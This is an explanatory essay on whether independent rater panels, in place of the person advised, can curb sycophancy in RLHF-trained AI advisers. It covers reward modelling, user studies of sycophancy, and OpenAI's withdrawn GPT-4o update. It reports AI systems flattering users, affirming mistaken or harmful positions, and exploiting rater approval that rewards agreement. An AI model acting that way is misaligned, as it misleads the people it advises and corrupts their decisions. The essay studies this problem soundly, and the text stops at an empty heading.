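# Independent rater panels as a substitute for principal approval of AI advice

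## What does it mean for a panel to rate advice in the principal's place?

An independent rater panel is a group of people who judge an AI system's advice in place of the person who asked for it. Human ratings play a large part in training chatbots and similar systems. People compare answers, and training makes the system more likely to give the kind they preferred. A system that learns from the approval of the person it advises can learn to tell that person what they want to hear. One proposed remedy is to have outsiders rate the advice instead, either experts or a deliberately varied group.

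Suppose a prime minister who is a few points ahead in the polls wants to call an election two years early, and asks an AI system whether she should. She is the principal, meaning the person or body (such as a cabinet or board) that the system serves and that decides what to do with the advice. The system is the adviser, and it could give either of two answers. In answer A, it tells her that the timing is excellent and that voters reward bold leaders. In answer B, it points out that her lead could vanish during the campaign, and that she would be staking two safe years in office on it. Principal approval means that she marks one answer as better, and her mark is used to train the adviser or to choose between versions of it.

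Answer A may be sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied position even when the facts or sound judgement go against it. They note that other researchers use the word more widely, for instance to include praise that goes beyond what the work deserves. The wider sense fits advice better, since an adviser can flatter a bad plan without saying anything false. Agreement alone does not make A sycophantic, though, since the early election may be a good idea.

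Leaders do consult AI systems on contested decisions. On 21 October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted answers from Google's chatbot Gemini to defend his decision to have the heads of two investigative and prosecution agencies attend cabinet meetings. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that favoured their side. One accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law. Gemini was not necessarily being sycophantic, because Lee's answer concerned what the law provides, one opponent had asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality, and both answers could be correct. But the episode does show how easily a leader can get an AI system's support for a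 decision already made.

Most such use is harder to see. Han (2026) reports in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* that President Trump has said he uses AI but declined to explain how. TechTarget, a trade publication, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives reported regularly using AI to support their decisions.

### How ratings train an adviser

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI first had people write good answers to a range of requests, and the system learned to imitate those answers. The system then produced several answers to a given request, and a person ranked them from best to worst, which amounts to a set of two-way comparisons.

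Nobody can sit and rate every answer during a long training run, so the developers fit a reward model: a second model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The aim is that a higher number should mean an answer that raters would like better. A common way to connect the numbers to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

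P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. When the gap is zero, the formula gives 50%. When A scores one point higher, it gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. We can also calculate the gap from the raters' preferences, since it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, and the gap is ln(1.5), about 0.41.

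Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model currently scores A one point above B, the penalty is about 0.31 when a rater picks A and about 1.31 when a rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores until the average penalty stops falling. Because the reward model works from the text of questions and answers, it can also score answers to questions no rater saw. Even if the prime minister's question is new, the model will score A and B based on what raters preferred elsewhere.

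In the last step the adviser writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The optimisation pressure is how strongly training favours those answers. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(β × gap), where β is the pressure and the gap is A's score minus B's. Strong pressure can turn a mild preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the adviser. Suppose the adviser starts out equally likely to give either answer, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β at 1, the adviser ends up giving A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 10, 98%.

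Real training only approximates this, and developers deliberately limit it. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the system drifted from its earlier, imitation-trained version. Developers can also apply pressure without further training by generating N answers to each question and returning only the highest-scoring one. Increasing N then has the same role as increasing β.

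This arithmetic is the same whether the prime minister, her staff, or forty strangers made the comparisons. When a panel rates advice in the principal's place, its comparisons replace the principal's, and nothing else in the method changes.

### Who wrote the question, and who judges the answer

A rating is author-coupled if the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, and independent if somebody else does. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects author-coupled ratings, and OpenAI has used them in training. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

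Author-coupled rating is a concern because people tend to reward agreement with themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, participants rated a sycophantic system's responses higher in quality and trusted it more. Shapira and colleagues describe one possible route, which they call self-agreement, in which a rater favours whichever answer matches the rater's own belief. A person who asks a question from a mistaken premise will still hold that premise when grading the replies, but a separate rater may not. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that author-coupled training produces more sycophantic advisers than independent rating does. Even if they are right, an outsider who happens to share the author's mistake will reward it just as the author would. If the prime minister's panel consists of her party's campaign staff,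 its ratings are technically independent but not much use.

Independent rating is nothing new. Researchers were already paying outside labelers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the data company Scale supplied the workers and tested them on items whose answers trusted labelers had agreed on. InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs. Of the requests used to train the reward model, 26,584 came from OpenAI's customers and 6,623 from the labelers themselves. So for about four fifths of the requests, the people judging the answers had not asked the question. (For the other fifth, authors and judges came from the same small pool.)

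OpenAI used outside raters as a practical way to get a system that followed instructions, so its example is a weak precedent for using a panel to guard against flattery. It told the contractors to work out what the user intended and judge the answers by that. During training, they were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI changed that priority only for its final evaluations, and even then it told raters in borderline cases to ask which answer they would rather receive themselves from a customer assistant. A rater who does this is imagining being the principal, and may reintroduce some of the principal's wish to hear good news. A panel meant to guard against flattery would need to ask something closer to "which answer would serve this person better, whether or not this person would enjoy reading it?"

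### Where a panel can act

A panel's most obvious job is to compare answers for training, but it can also replace the principal in writing the criteria raters use and in deciding whether to release a finished model.

Whoever writes the rating criteria also shapes the result. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the system was therefore learning the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, for example, and they suspected that this came partly from their own instruction to reward humility about what one knows. If the prime minister's office wrote the instructions and asked raters to favour advice that is "constructive" about the government's programme, forty perfectly independent raters could apply that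 rule faithfully and still train a system to flatter the government. A principal may well have more influence over the advice by controlling the criteria than by sitting on the panel.

OpenAI's mistake with its GPT-4o update was the decision to release it. Before launch, some of the company's own expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users, found within days that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and withdrew the update. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

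The case supports giving outsiders a say in release decisions, with some reservations. These testers were OpenAI's own people, so they were independent of the users but not of the company. They also did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The episode does show fairly plainly that a panel with only an advisory role can be overruled when approval figures are good. If the prime minister's government were choosing between two versions of an adviser, a panel would need the power to block one of them, or at least to make the government explain any decision to overrule the panel.

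### Experts and varied panels

Expert raters, unlike lay raters, have professional training in the subject of the advice, so they can catch advice that sounds right but isn't. A pollster can tell whether the prime minister's lead is large enough to be meaningful, and a constitutional lawyer can tell whether she may dissolve parliament. A lay rater who can't check either point has to judge by how convincing the answer sounds. OpenAI moved partway toward expert raters with *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by searching the web. Because the work was hard, its contractors mostly had at least a university degree, and the researchers completed around 100 of the comparisons themselves to see how often the contractors agreed with them. General education still falls well short of expertise in the subject. For InstructGPT, OpenAI generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise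 they lacked, which avoids some bad ratings but leaves the difficult advice unrated.

A panel chosen for diversity is supposed to keep any one group's beliefs from setting the reward. Suppose, for illustration, that raters who share the prime minister's optimism prefer answer A 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. A panel made up entirely of optimists produces a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of A. If half the panel are optimists, A wins 60% of comparisons and the gap falls to 0.41. If a quarter are, A wins half of them and the gap disappears. The gap shrinks because the mix of raters changes, even though no individual rater has become less biased. This correction also depends on the error being unevenly spread across the population. If nearly the whole country shares a misconception, a representative panel will share it too.

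A diverse panel is hard to recruit. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly on how well they recognised content that different groups would find sensitive, but for legal reasons it could not hire by demographic criteria. Ouyang and colleagues say that the group did not represent the people the system would affect. A panel can include both experts and a range of lay people, but someone then has to decide whose ratings count when they disagree.

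### Four doubts

Raters on a panel will sometimes disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when judging the same answers. Two people choosing between a pair of answers at random would agree half the time, so 73% leaves a lot of disagreement. Most comparisons had only one rater, so much of that disagreement went undetected.

Outsiders may also prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour an answer because it feels supportive or saves the user's face, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. A panellist who reads the prime minister's hopeful question could find answer B needlessly cold. If that reaction is common, independent panels remove less of the problem than they appear to.

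The adviser may also engage in panel-pleasing, shaping its advice to the panel's tastes and beliefs at the expense of its quality for the principal. The optimisation pressure that would have pushed the adviser towards the prime minister's preferences now pushes it towards the panel's. Political scientists, for example, might like answers full of caveats and references to past elections, which would be less useful to a prime minister who has to decide by Friday.

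The last doubt concerns context-blind rating, which means rating advice without knowing the recipient's circumstances. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers could misread what a user wanted because they saw only the text of the request, and that they could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. For a head of government, the missing circumstances may determine which advice is better. Perhaps the prime minister knows that her coalition partner will walk out next month and that she does not have the two safe years. A panel that does not know this would sensibly vote for answer B.

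## What goes wrong when the advised person is the judge?

A panel with all these faults could still be better than principal approval, depending on how badly principals judge advice. Their approval is a bad guide if they rate agreeable advice more highly and that advice also serves them worse. There is good evidence that people prefer agreement when discussing their own conflicts, but the evidence that agreeable advice harms their decisions is more mixed.

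### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 leading AI models with people on 3,027 general requests for advice. Human answers endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the writer in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When given statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the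 time.

These rates leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. On the general requests, a typical model took a side in only about 885 cases. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Cheng and colleagues report that their Reddit result holds when online crowdworkers supply the human judgements. When Maier and colleagues compared ChatGPT with paid human advisers in live chats, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, against 47% of the humans. So AI models probably are more agreeable than people, even if Reddit exaggerates the difference.

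Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people. The published version reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, while a 2025 preprint reported two with 1,604. In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. They did not know that voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour, then rated, as the writer, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic group's ratings differed from the other group's.

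| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

Participants had no stake in the imagined disputes, so those experiments show how people respond when they take on someone else's point of view. They saw only a short description and one reply, which may be why the reply influenced them so much. The live chat is a better guide to how a principal would behave. Its effects on judgement were smaller but in the same direction, and participants still rated the sycophantic chatbot higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

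Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". This makes the problem hard to fix with better instructions to the principal. If the prime minister is told to reward only impartial advice, she may sincerely choose answer A, because a reply that agrees with her looks impartial to her.

The experiments have two important gaps. The first is that every reply either endorsed or criticised the person, because the researchers found that people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the 9% comes from enjoying flattery and how much from disliking criticism. This may not matter much for training, which would favour the agreeable answer in both cases and could turn a small preference into a strong tendency. The second, more serious gap is that nobody knew who was at fault in the real disputes, and being less willing to apologise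 is a bad outcome only if an apology is due. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit vote gives some reason to think it was.

### Decisions and tasks with measurable results

An adviser can flatter people and still leave them better off, if it also tells them something useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 US adults and 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as estimating a tax bill or deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

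The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it pulled people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a correct answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely explanation is that the other 38% of considerations included things people had overlooked. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

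Most of this benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as when people decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by less than the ordinary chatbot did (though this difference was not always statistically significant), while making people more certain of their choices. Participants rated it only slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They rated the newer GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points. Approval here did track quality, but it differed much more between the newer and older models than between the more sycophantic chatbot and the ordinary one.

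Both of these chatbots were sycophantic, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would mark down a frank one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a frank one alongside three other versions of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. The frank version, which they called objective, was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. All four did equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version still had the right answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified version, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

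The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. People liked the objective version least. Its average rating for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. For satisfaction, it averaged 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified version. Ratings of the unmodified version did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the most reliable version. They would also have no good reason to choose the version that was right 60% of the time under pressure over the one that was right 9% of the time.

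Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, so their experiment does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. They also did not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. If the objective version scored badly because it sounded cold, developers could train it to sound warmer and keep the principal as the rater. That won't be enough if people dislike being contradicted, however politely. The case for a panel depends a good deal on which explanation is right, and this experiment can't settle that.

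The objective version did not clearly help anyone either. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the unmodified one, but this is an improvement only if they had been too confident. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written to complain to a landlord about noise. Those with the objective version added more words, but an AI grader's scores for the final emails did not differ significantly. The task may have been too easy to show how much frank feedback helps.

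Maier and colleagues also found a large difference in how people rated advice, but no statistically significant difference in how they acted after it. Their 572 participants included people who had to decide how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some of these people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those advised by ChatGPT rated the advice higher than those advised by a person did, by 0.89 standard deviations for quality and 0.92 for trustworthiness. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of AI advice on donations.

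The high ratings may have little to do with flattery. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. Still, the more people thought their adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found the adviser, whether human or AI.

When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model seems to have adapted its advice to what each person already wanted. That may have been reasonable, since the money was theirs to keep. But the people rating the advice, like a prime minister who sees only answer A, could not know that the model would have recommended something very different if it had not heard from them first.

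Flattery may do the most damage when the advice concerns a person's own conduct and there is no answer to check it against, which would reconcile these results. The disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were like this, while estimating a tax bill is not. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may distort choices more where a person's identity or ego is involved. The prime minister's decision involves both kinds of question. She can check her lead in the polls, but her self-image could easily distort her judgment of whether voters would welcome an early chance to re-elect her.

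### Ratings before and after acting on advice

Experiments last a few minutes, and participants rarely have to live with the consequences. Data from a real product can show whether people change their minds later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning distort their beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that strangers are following them, or call a user's partner "toxic" after hearing only the user's side. An AI model classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them.

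Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The ratings were sometimes lower when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Conversations like these got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, still gave above-average ratings.

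The drop in approval is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified harm from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The finding that approval stayed high among people with false beliefs is more informative. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating would help when advice fails obviously, but it would do little for people who still don't know they were misled.

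The data are consistent with people preferring advice that undermines their judgement, but they don't prove it. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply to the same message. Anthropic also points out that users who leave ratings may not be typical, and that they tend to rate conversations that were especially good or bad.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest public case of user approval misleading a developer, both in training and in the decision to release. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and a signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

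Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers felt that something was off. They were experienced model designers whose job included catching problems that such tests miss, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

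The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

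The experts' warning was vague and did not name sycophancy, so this case does not clearly show that they judged better than users. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they usually felt uneasy about something, their doubts this time were weak evidence of a problem, and the company's choice was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. We also can't tell from this case whether these experts would have marked down flattering answers if they had been rating them one at a time for training.

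User feedback, which OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release, was also one of the signals that revealed the problem. People may enjoy a flattering reply and click the thumbs-up, then tire of the flattery after a few days.

We also can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and has not published a test that removed only that signal. It did not say who or what supplied the main reward signal, either. If outside raters supplied it, the episode would be good evidence that independent rating restrains flattery, but if it came from something else, such as automated checks against written rules, the episode would provide very little evidence about panels.

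In response, OpenAI committed to blocking future releases if experts' impressions are negative, even when A/B tests look good, which takes some power away from users. But it also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which keeps them as judges but asks for their judgment later.

### Do these findings apply to powerful principals?

Any conclusion about powerful principals is an extrapolation from this research. None of the experiments studied heads of government, ministers or chief executives. The participants were mostly members of the public whom researchers recruited online in the US and paid. Sharma and colleagues note that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, but their data don't show which users, if any, hold office.

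Leaders may be worse judges of the advice they receive because their decisions are often public and tied to their reputation. Such decisions are more like the personal disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments than like a tax calculation. When President Lee posted Gemini's answers, he was defending a decision he had already made, and an answer that undermined it would have been embarrassing. Cheng and colleagues also found that the effects of sycophancy persisted after they controlled for age, personality and attitudes to AI. That makes it less likely that leaders are immune, though the researchers did not measure power or experience of command.

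Sharma and colleagues describe a pattern that may be relevant, in which some users insisted that Claude address them with titles such as "Master". The researchers suggest that this could feed an inflated sense of authority, but they did not measure any effect on the users. They found these cases by accident while looking for users who submitted to the AI.

On the other hand, leaders have staff who can check an AI system's claims and opponents eager to expose its mistakes. Many also have long experience with flatterers. Familiarity with AI may help too, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others. In Anthropic's data, about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some risk of disempowerment, compared with 3% for legal and government matters and 1.2% for business and finance.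 This comparison is only suggestive, because most people asking about legal matters are presumably not government leaders.

Leaders generally wait longer than most users to see how advice turns out. Someone who sends a bad message to a partner may regret it within the hour. If the prime minister follows answer A, calls the election and loses, she will find out within weeks that the advice was bad, or at least unlucky. But if she follows answer B and waits, she will never learn how an early election would have gone. The results of a pension reform or a defence purchase may take ten years to appear, and the developers will have retrained the adviser many times by then. She would therefore have to rate most of the advice before anyone knew whether it was good.

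When a company averages the clicks of millions of users, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, but the liking for agreement that most of them share does not. An adviser trained only on one principal's ratings would have no other ratings to offset her mistakes, so it would learn her particular misconceptions as well as her liking for agreement.

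## Are outsiders less swayed by flattery aimed at someone else?

The main argument for a panel is that flattery works mostly on the person it flatters. Suppose a prime minister has wanted an early election for weeks, and an AI adviser tells her that voters reward bold leaders. She likes hearing this, but a stranger who reads the same sentence isn't flattered by it and has no plan to defend. If strangers rate the answer lower than she does, an adviser trained on their ratings should learn to flatter her less.

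Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people often flatter each other in meetings and other semi-public settings, where bystanders may ridicule it. An AI system usually flatters one user in private. A panel would serve as the missing bystanders, and the evidence suggests that it would help a good deal with gushing praise but much less with quiet agreement.

### How raters' preferences become a reward for agreement

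Shapira and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. Take a question x whose author believes something false. Suppose the prime minister asks how to make the most of an early election, on the assumption that a lead of a few points always survives a campaign. Every possible answer either goes along with that assumption or corrects it. Call an agreeing answer y₁ and a correcting answer y₀, and let P_x(y₁ ≻ y₀) be the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₀. With the Bradley-Terry formula, their mixed-pair bias statistic is

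B(x) = the average, over pairs of y₁ and y₀, of ln[ P_x(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P_x(y₁ ≻ y₀)) ]

We pair agreeing answers with correcting ones and average the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, giving more weight to answers the adviser was more likely to give before training. The pairs are "mixed" because each has one answer of each kind. The reward model can't learn whether raters prefer agreement to correction from a comparison between two agreeing answers.

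When raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the average gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers. A positive B means that answers agreeing with this false belief get higher rewards on average, so light training will make the adviser agree with it more often. A negative B means the reverse. When the formula fits badly, the sign of B is reliable only if B is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. Under heavy optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average.

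Shapira and colleagues looked for this gap in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so a reward for agreement is common, although the correcting answers scored higher more often. Where agreeing answers scored higher, picking the best-scoring of N answers produced more sycophancy as N grew. On the other questions, it produced less.

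These experiments did not compare reward models trained on authors' ratings with ones trained on outsiders' ratings, so the conjecture about author-coupled rating rests on reasoning about why B would be positive. In a direct test, each author and one stranger would rate the same answers. Researchers would fit one reward model to the authors' ratings and another to the strangers', then compare the two values of B and the resulting advisers.

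### Why independence removes only part of the bias

A panel reduces self-agreement because outsiders are less likely to share the author's mistake. It doesn't directly address the other source of bias that Shapira and colleagues suggest, which is that raters prefer supportive answers even when they know those answers are wrong.

How much an outside panel lowers B depends on which of these explanations is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose people rating answers to their own mistaken questions prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, so B is 1.39. If self-agreement is the whole explanation, outsiders who share the mistake will also choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. Suppose those who know better choose it 20% of the time. If one panel member in ten shares the mistake, the panel then chooses the agreeing answer only 26% of the time, and B drops to −1.05. But if the taste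 for support is the whole explanation, and outsiders have it as strongly as the people who asked, the panel chooses the agreeing answer 80% of the time and B stays at 1.39.

The authors' own ratings look identical in both cases, so a developer can't learn from them how much a panel would help. The developer would need ratings from outsiders whose beliefs about the question are known.

A more varied panel has the same limit. Variety partly cancels out raters' optimism and pessimism about early elections, but not their tendency to side with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that B can be positive both for questions that assume one side of a debate and for questions that assume the other. A politically balanced panel could therefore train an adviser to tell the prime minister that her timing is excellent and the leader of the opposition that it is reckless.

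Their proposed remedy would work against both kinds of bias. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and must know that the belief is false. That is feasible for trivia questions, but much harder when the prime minister is asking for advice precisely because nobody is sure whether she is right.

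### Watching someone else being flattered

Psychologists have studied flattery between people for decades, usually as a form of ingratiation, which means behaving in ways meant to make others like you. In one common design, some participants receive compliments from another person while others only watch. The psychologist Roos Vonk writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while its targets are less suspicious and usually like the flatterer more. According to Vonk, targets are happy to be flattered and so have little reason to look closely.

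Observers are especially quick to notice when a subordinate flatters a superior, because the subordinate obviously has something to gain. Vonk named this the "slime effect" in 1998, meaning that otherwise likeable behaviour arouses suspicion when it is aimed at a boss. This seems promising for a panel that judges advice to a head of government, but Du and colleagues stress that an AI adviser has no self-interest in the usual sense. Panellists may therefore lack the cue that makes a fawning civil servant easy to spot.

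The size of the difference between targets and observers is less certain than its direction. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation made people like the ingratiator more but only slightly improved their ratings of the ingratiator's performance. The effects also varied with whether the judge was the target or an observer. According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post that summarises Gordon's figures, the analysis covered 69 studies and found that flattery raised judgements by 0.31 standard deviations, that agreeing with someone's opinions raised them by 0.23, and that both worked less well when people saw through them.

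If flattery mainly affects liking rather than judgments of performance, a panellist asked "which answer do you prefer?" is more likely to be swayed by it than one asked "which answer gives the better account of the risks?" The same is true of the principal, so asking the principal the second question would provide some of a panel's benefit without needing a panel.

Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled studies of job candidates who tried to impress an interviewer, and separated those in which the interviewer gave the rating from those in which an observer did. Across all tactics, including self-promotion, candidates' efforts had a correlation of 0.27 with interviewers' ratings and 0.11 with observers' ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) For tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery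 and agreeing with their opinions, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.09. Both correlations were less than half as large for observers, which suggests that these tactics impress outsiders less.

But this comparison is weaker than it looks. Only eight of the results came from observers, and the plausible range for their overall correlation (−0.06 to 0.29) overlaps the interviewers' range (0.19 to 0.35). Candidates in the observer studies also used these tactics less often. And self-promotion, which doesn't flatter anyone else, lost as much of its effect as flattery did, falling from 0.30 to 0.13.

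Peck and Levashina's explanation is that an interviewer has to ask questions, keep up a conversation and judge the candidate all at once, while an observer only has to judge. If that is right, some of the observers' advantage comes from having an easier job. A prime minister reading an answer also only has to judge, so a panel might improve on her ratings by less than observers improve on those of interviewers.

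Some experiments have found that observers warm to a flatterer too. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate. In the first experiment, with 63 students, a candidate for a student post praised students in the reader's own department, students in another department, or nobody. Readers whose department was praised rated him significantly higher than readers of the speech without praise. Ratings from those who saw him praise another department fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. A second, larger experiment used a political candidate who addressed either students or farmers. From the two experiments, Cavazza and Guidetti conclude that flattery improved a candidate's standing with observers as well as with the people he flattered, and that suspicion of his motives did not account for the results.

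These experiments suggest that someone who speaks kindly of others comes across as kind. A panellist might react the same way to an adviser that speaks warmly to the prime minister. But the compliment in the experiments was a single mild sentence about a group. Readers were also judging a person, whereas a panel judges advice and has less reason to care whether the adviser is nice.

Observers who react badly to flattery may do so for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) traced the reaction to envy. HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong university, describes their four experiments, in which people observed a salesperson compliment another customer's dress sense. Observers at first reacted negatively even to flattery that seemed sincere, because they compared themselves with the customer, though on reflection they could judge such flattery favourably.

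A panellist who envies the prime minister and dislikes seeing her praised will mark down deserved praise as well as undeserved praise, and the adviser may learn never to tell the prime minister that a plan is good. Careful deliberation could correct this by overriding the panellist's dislike of praise, but that could also let polished flattery through.

### Reasoning about someone else's problem

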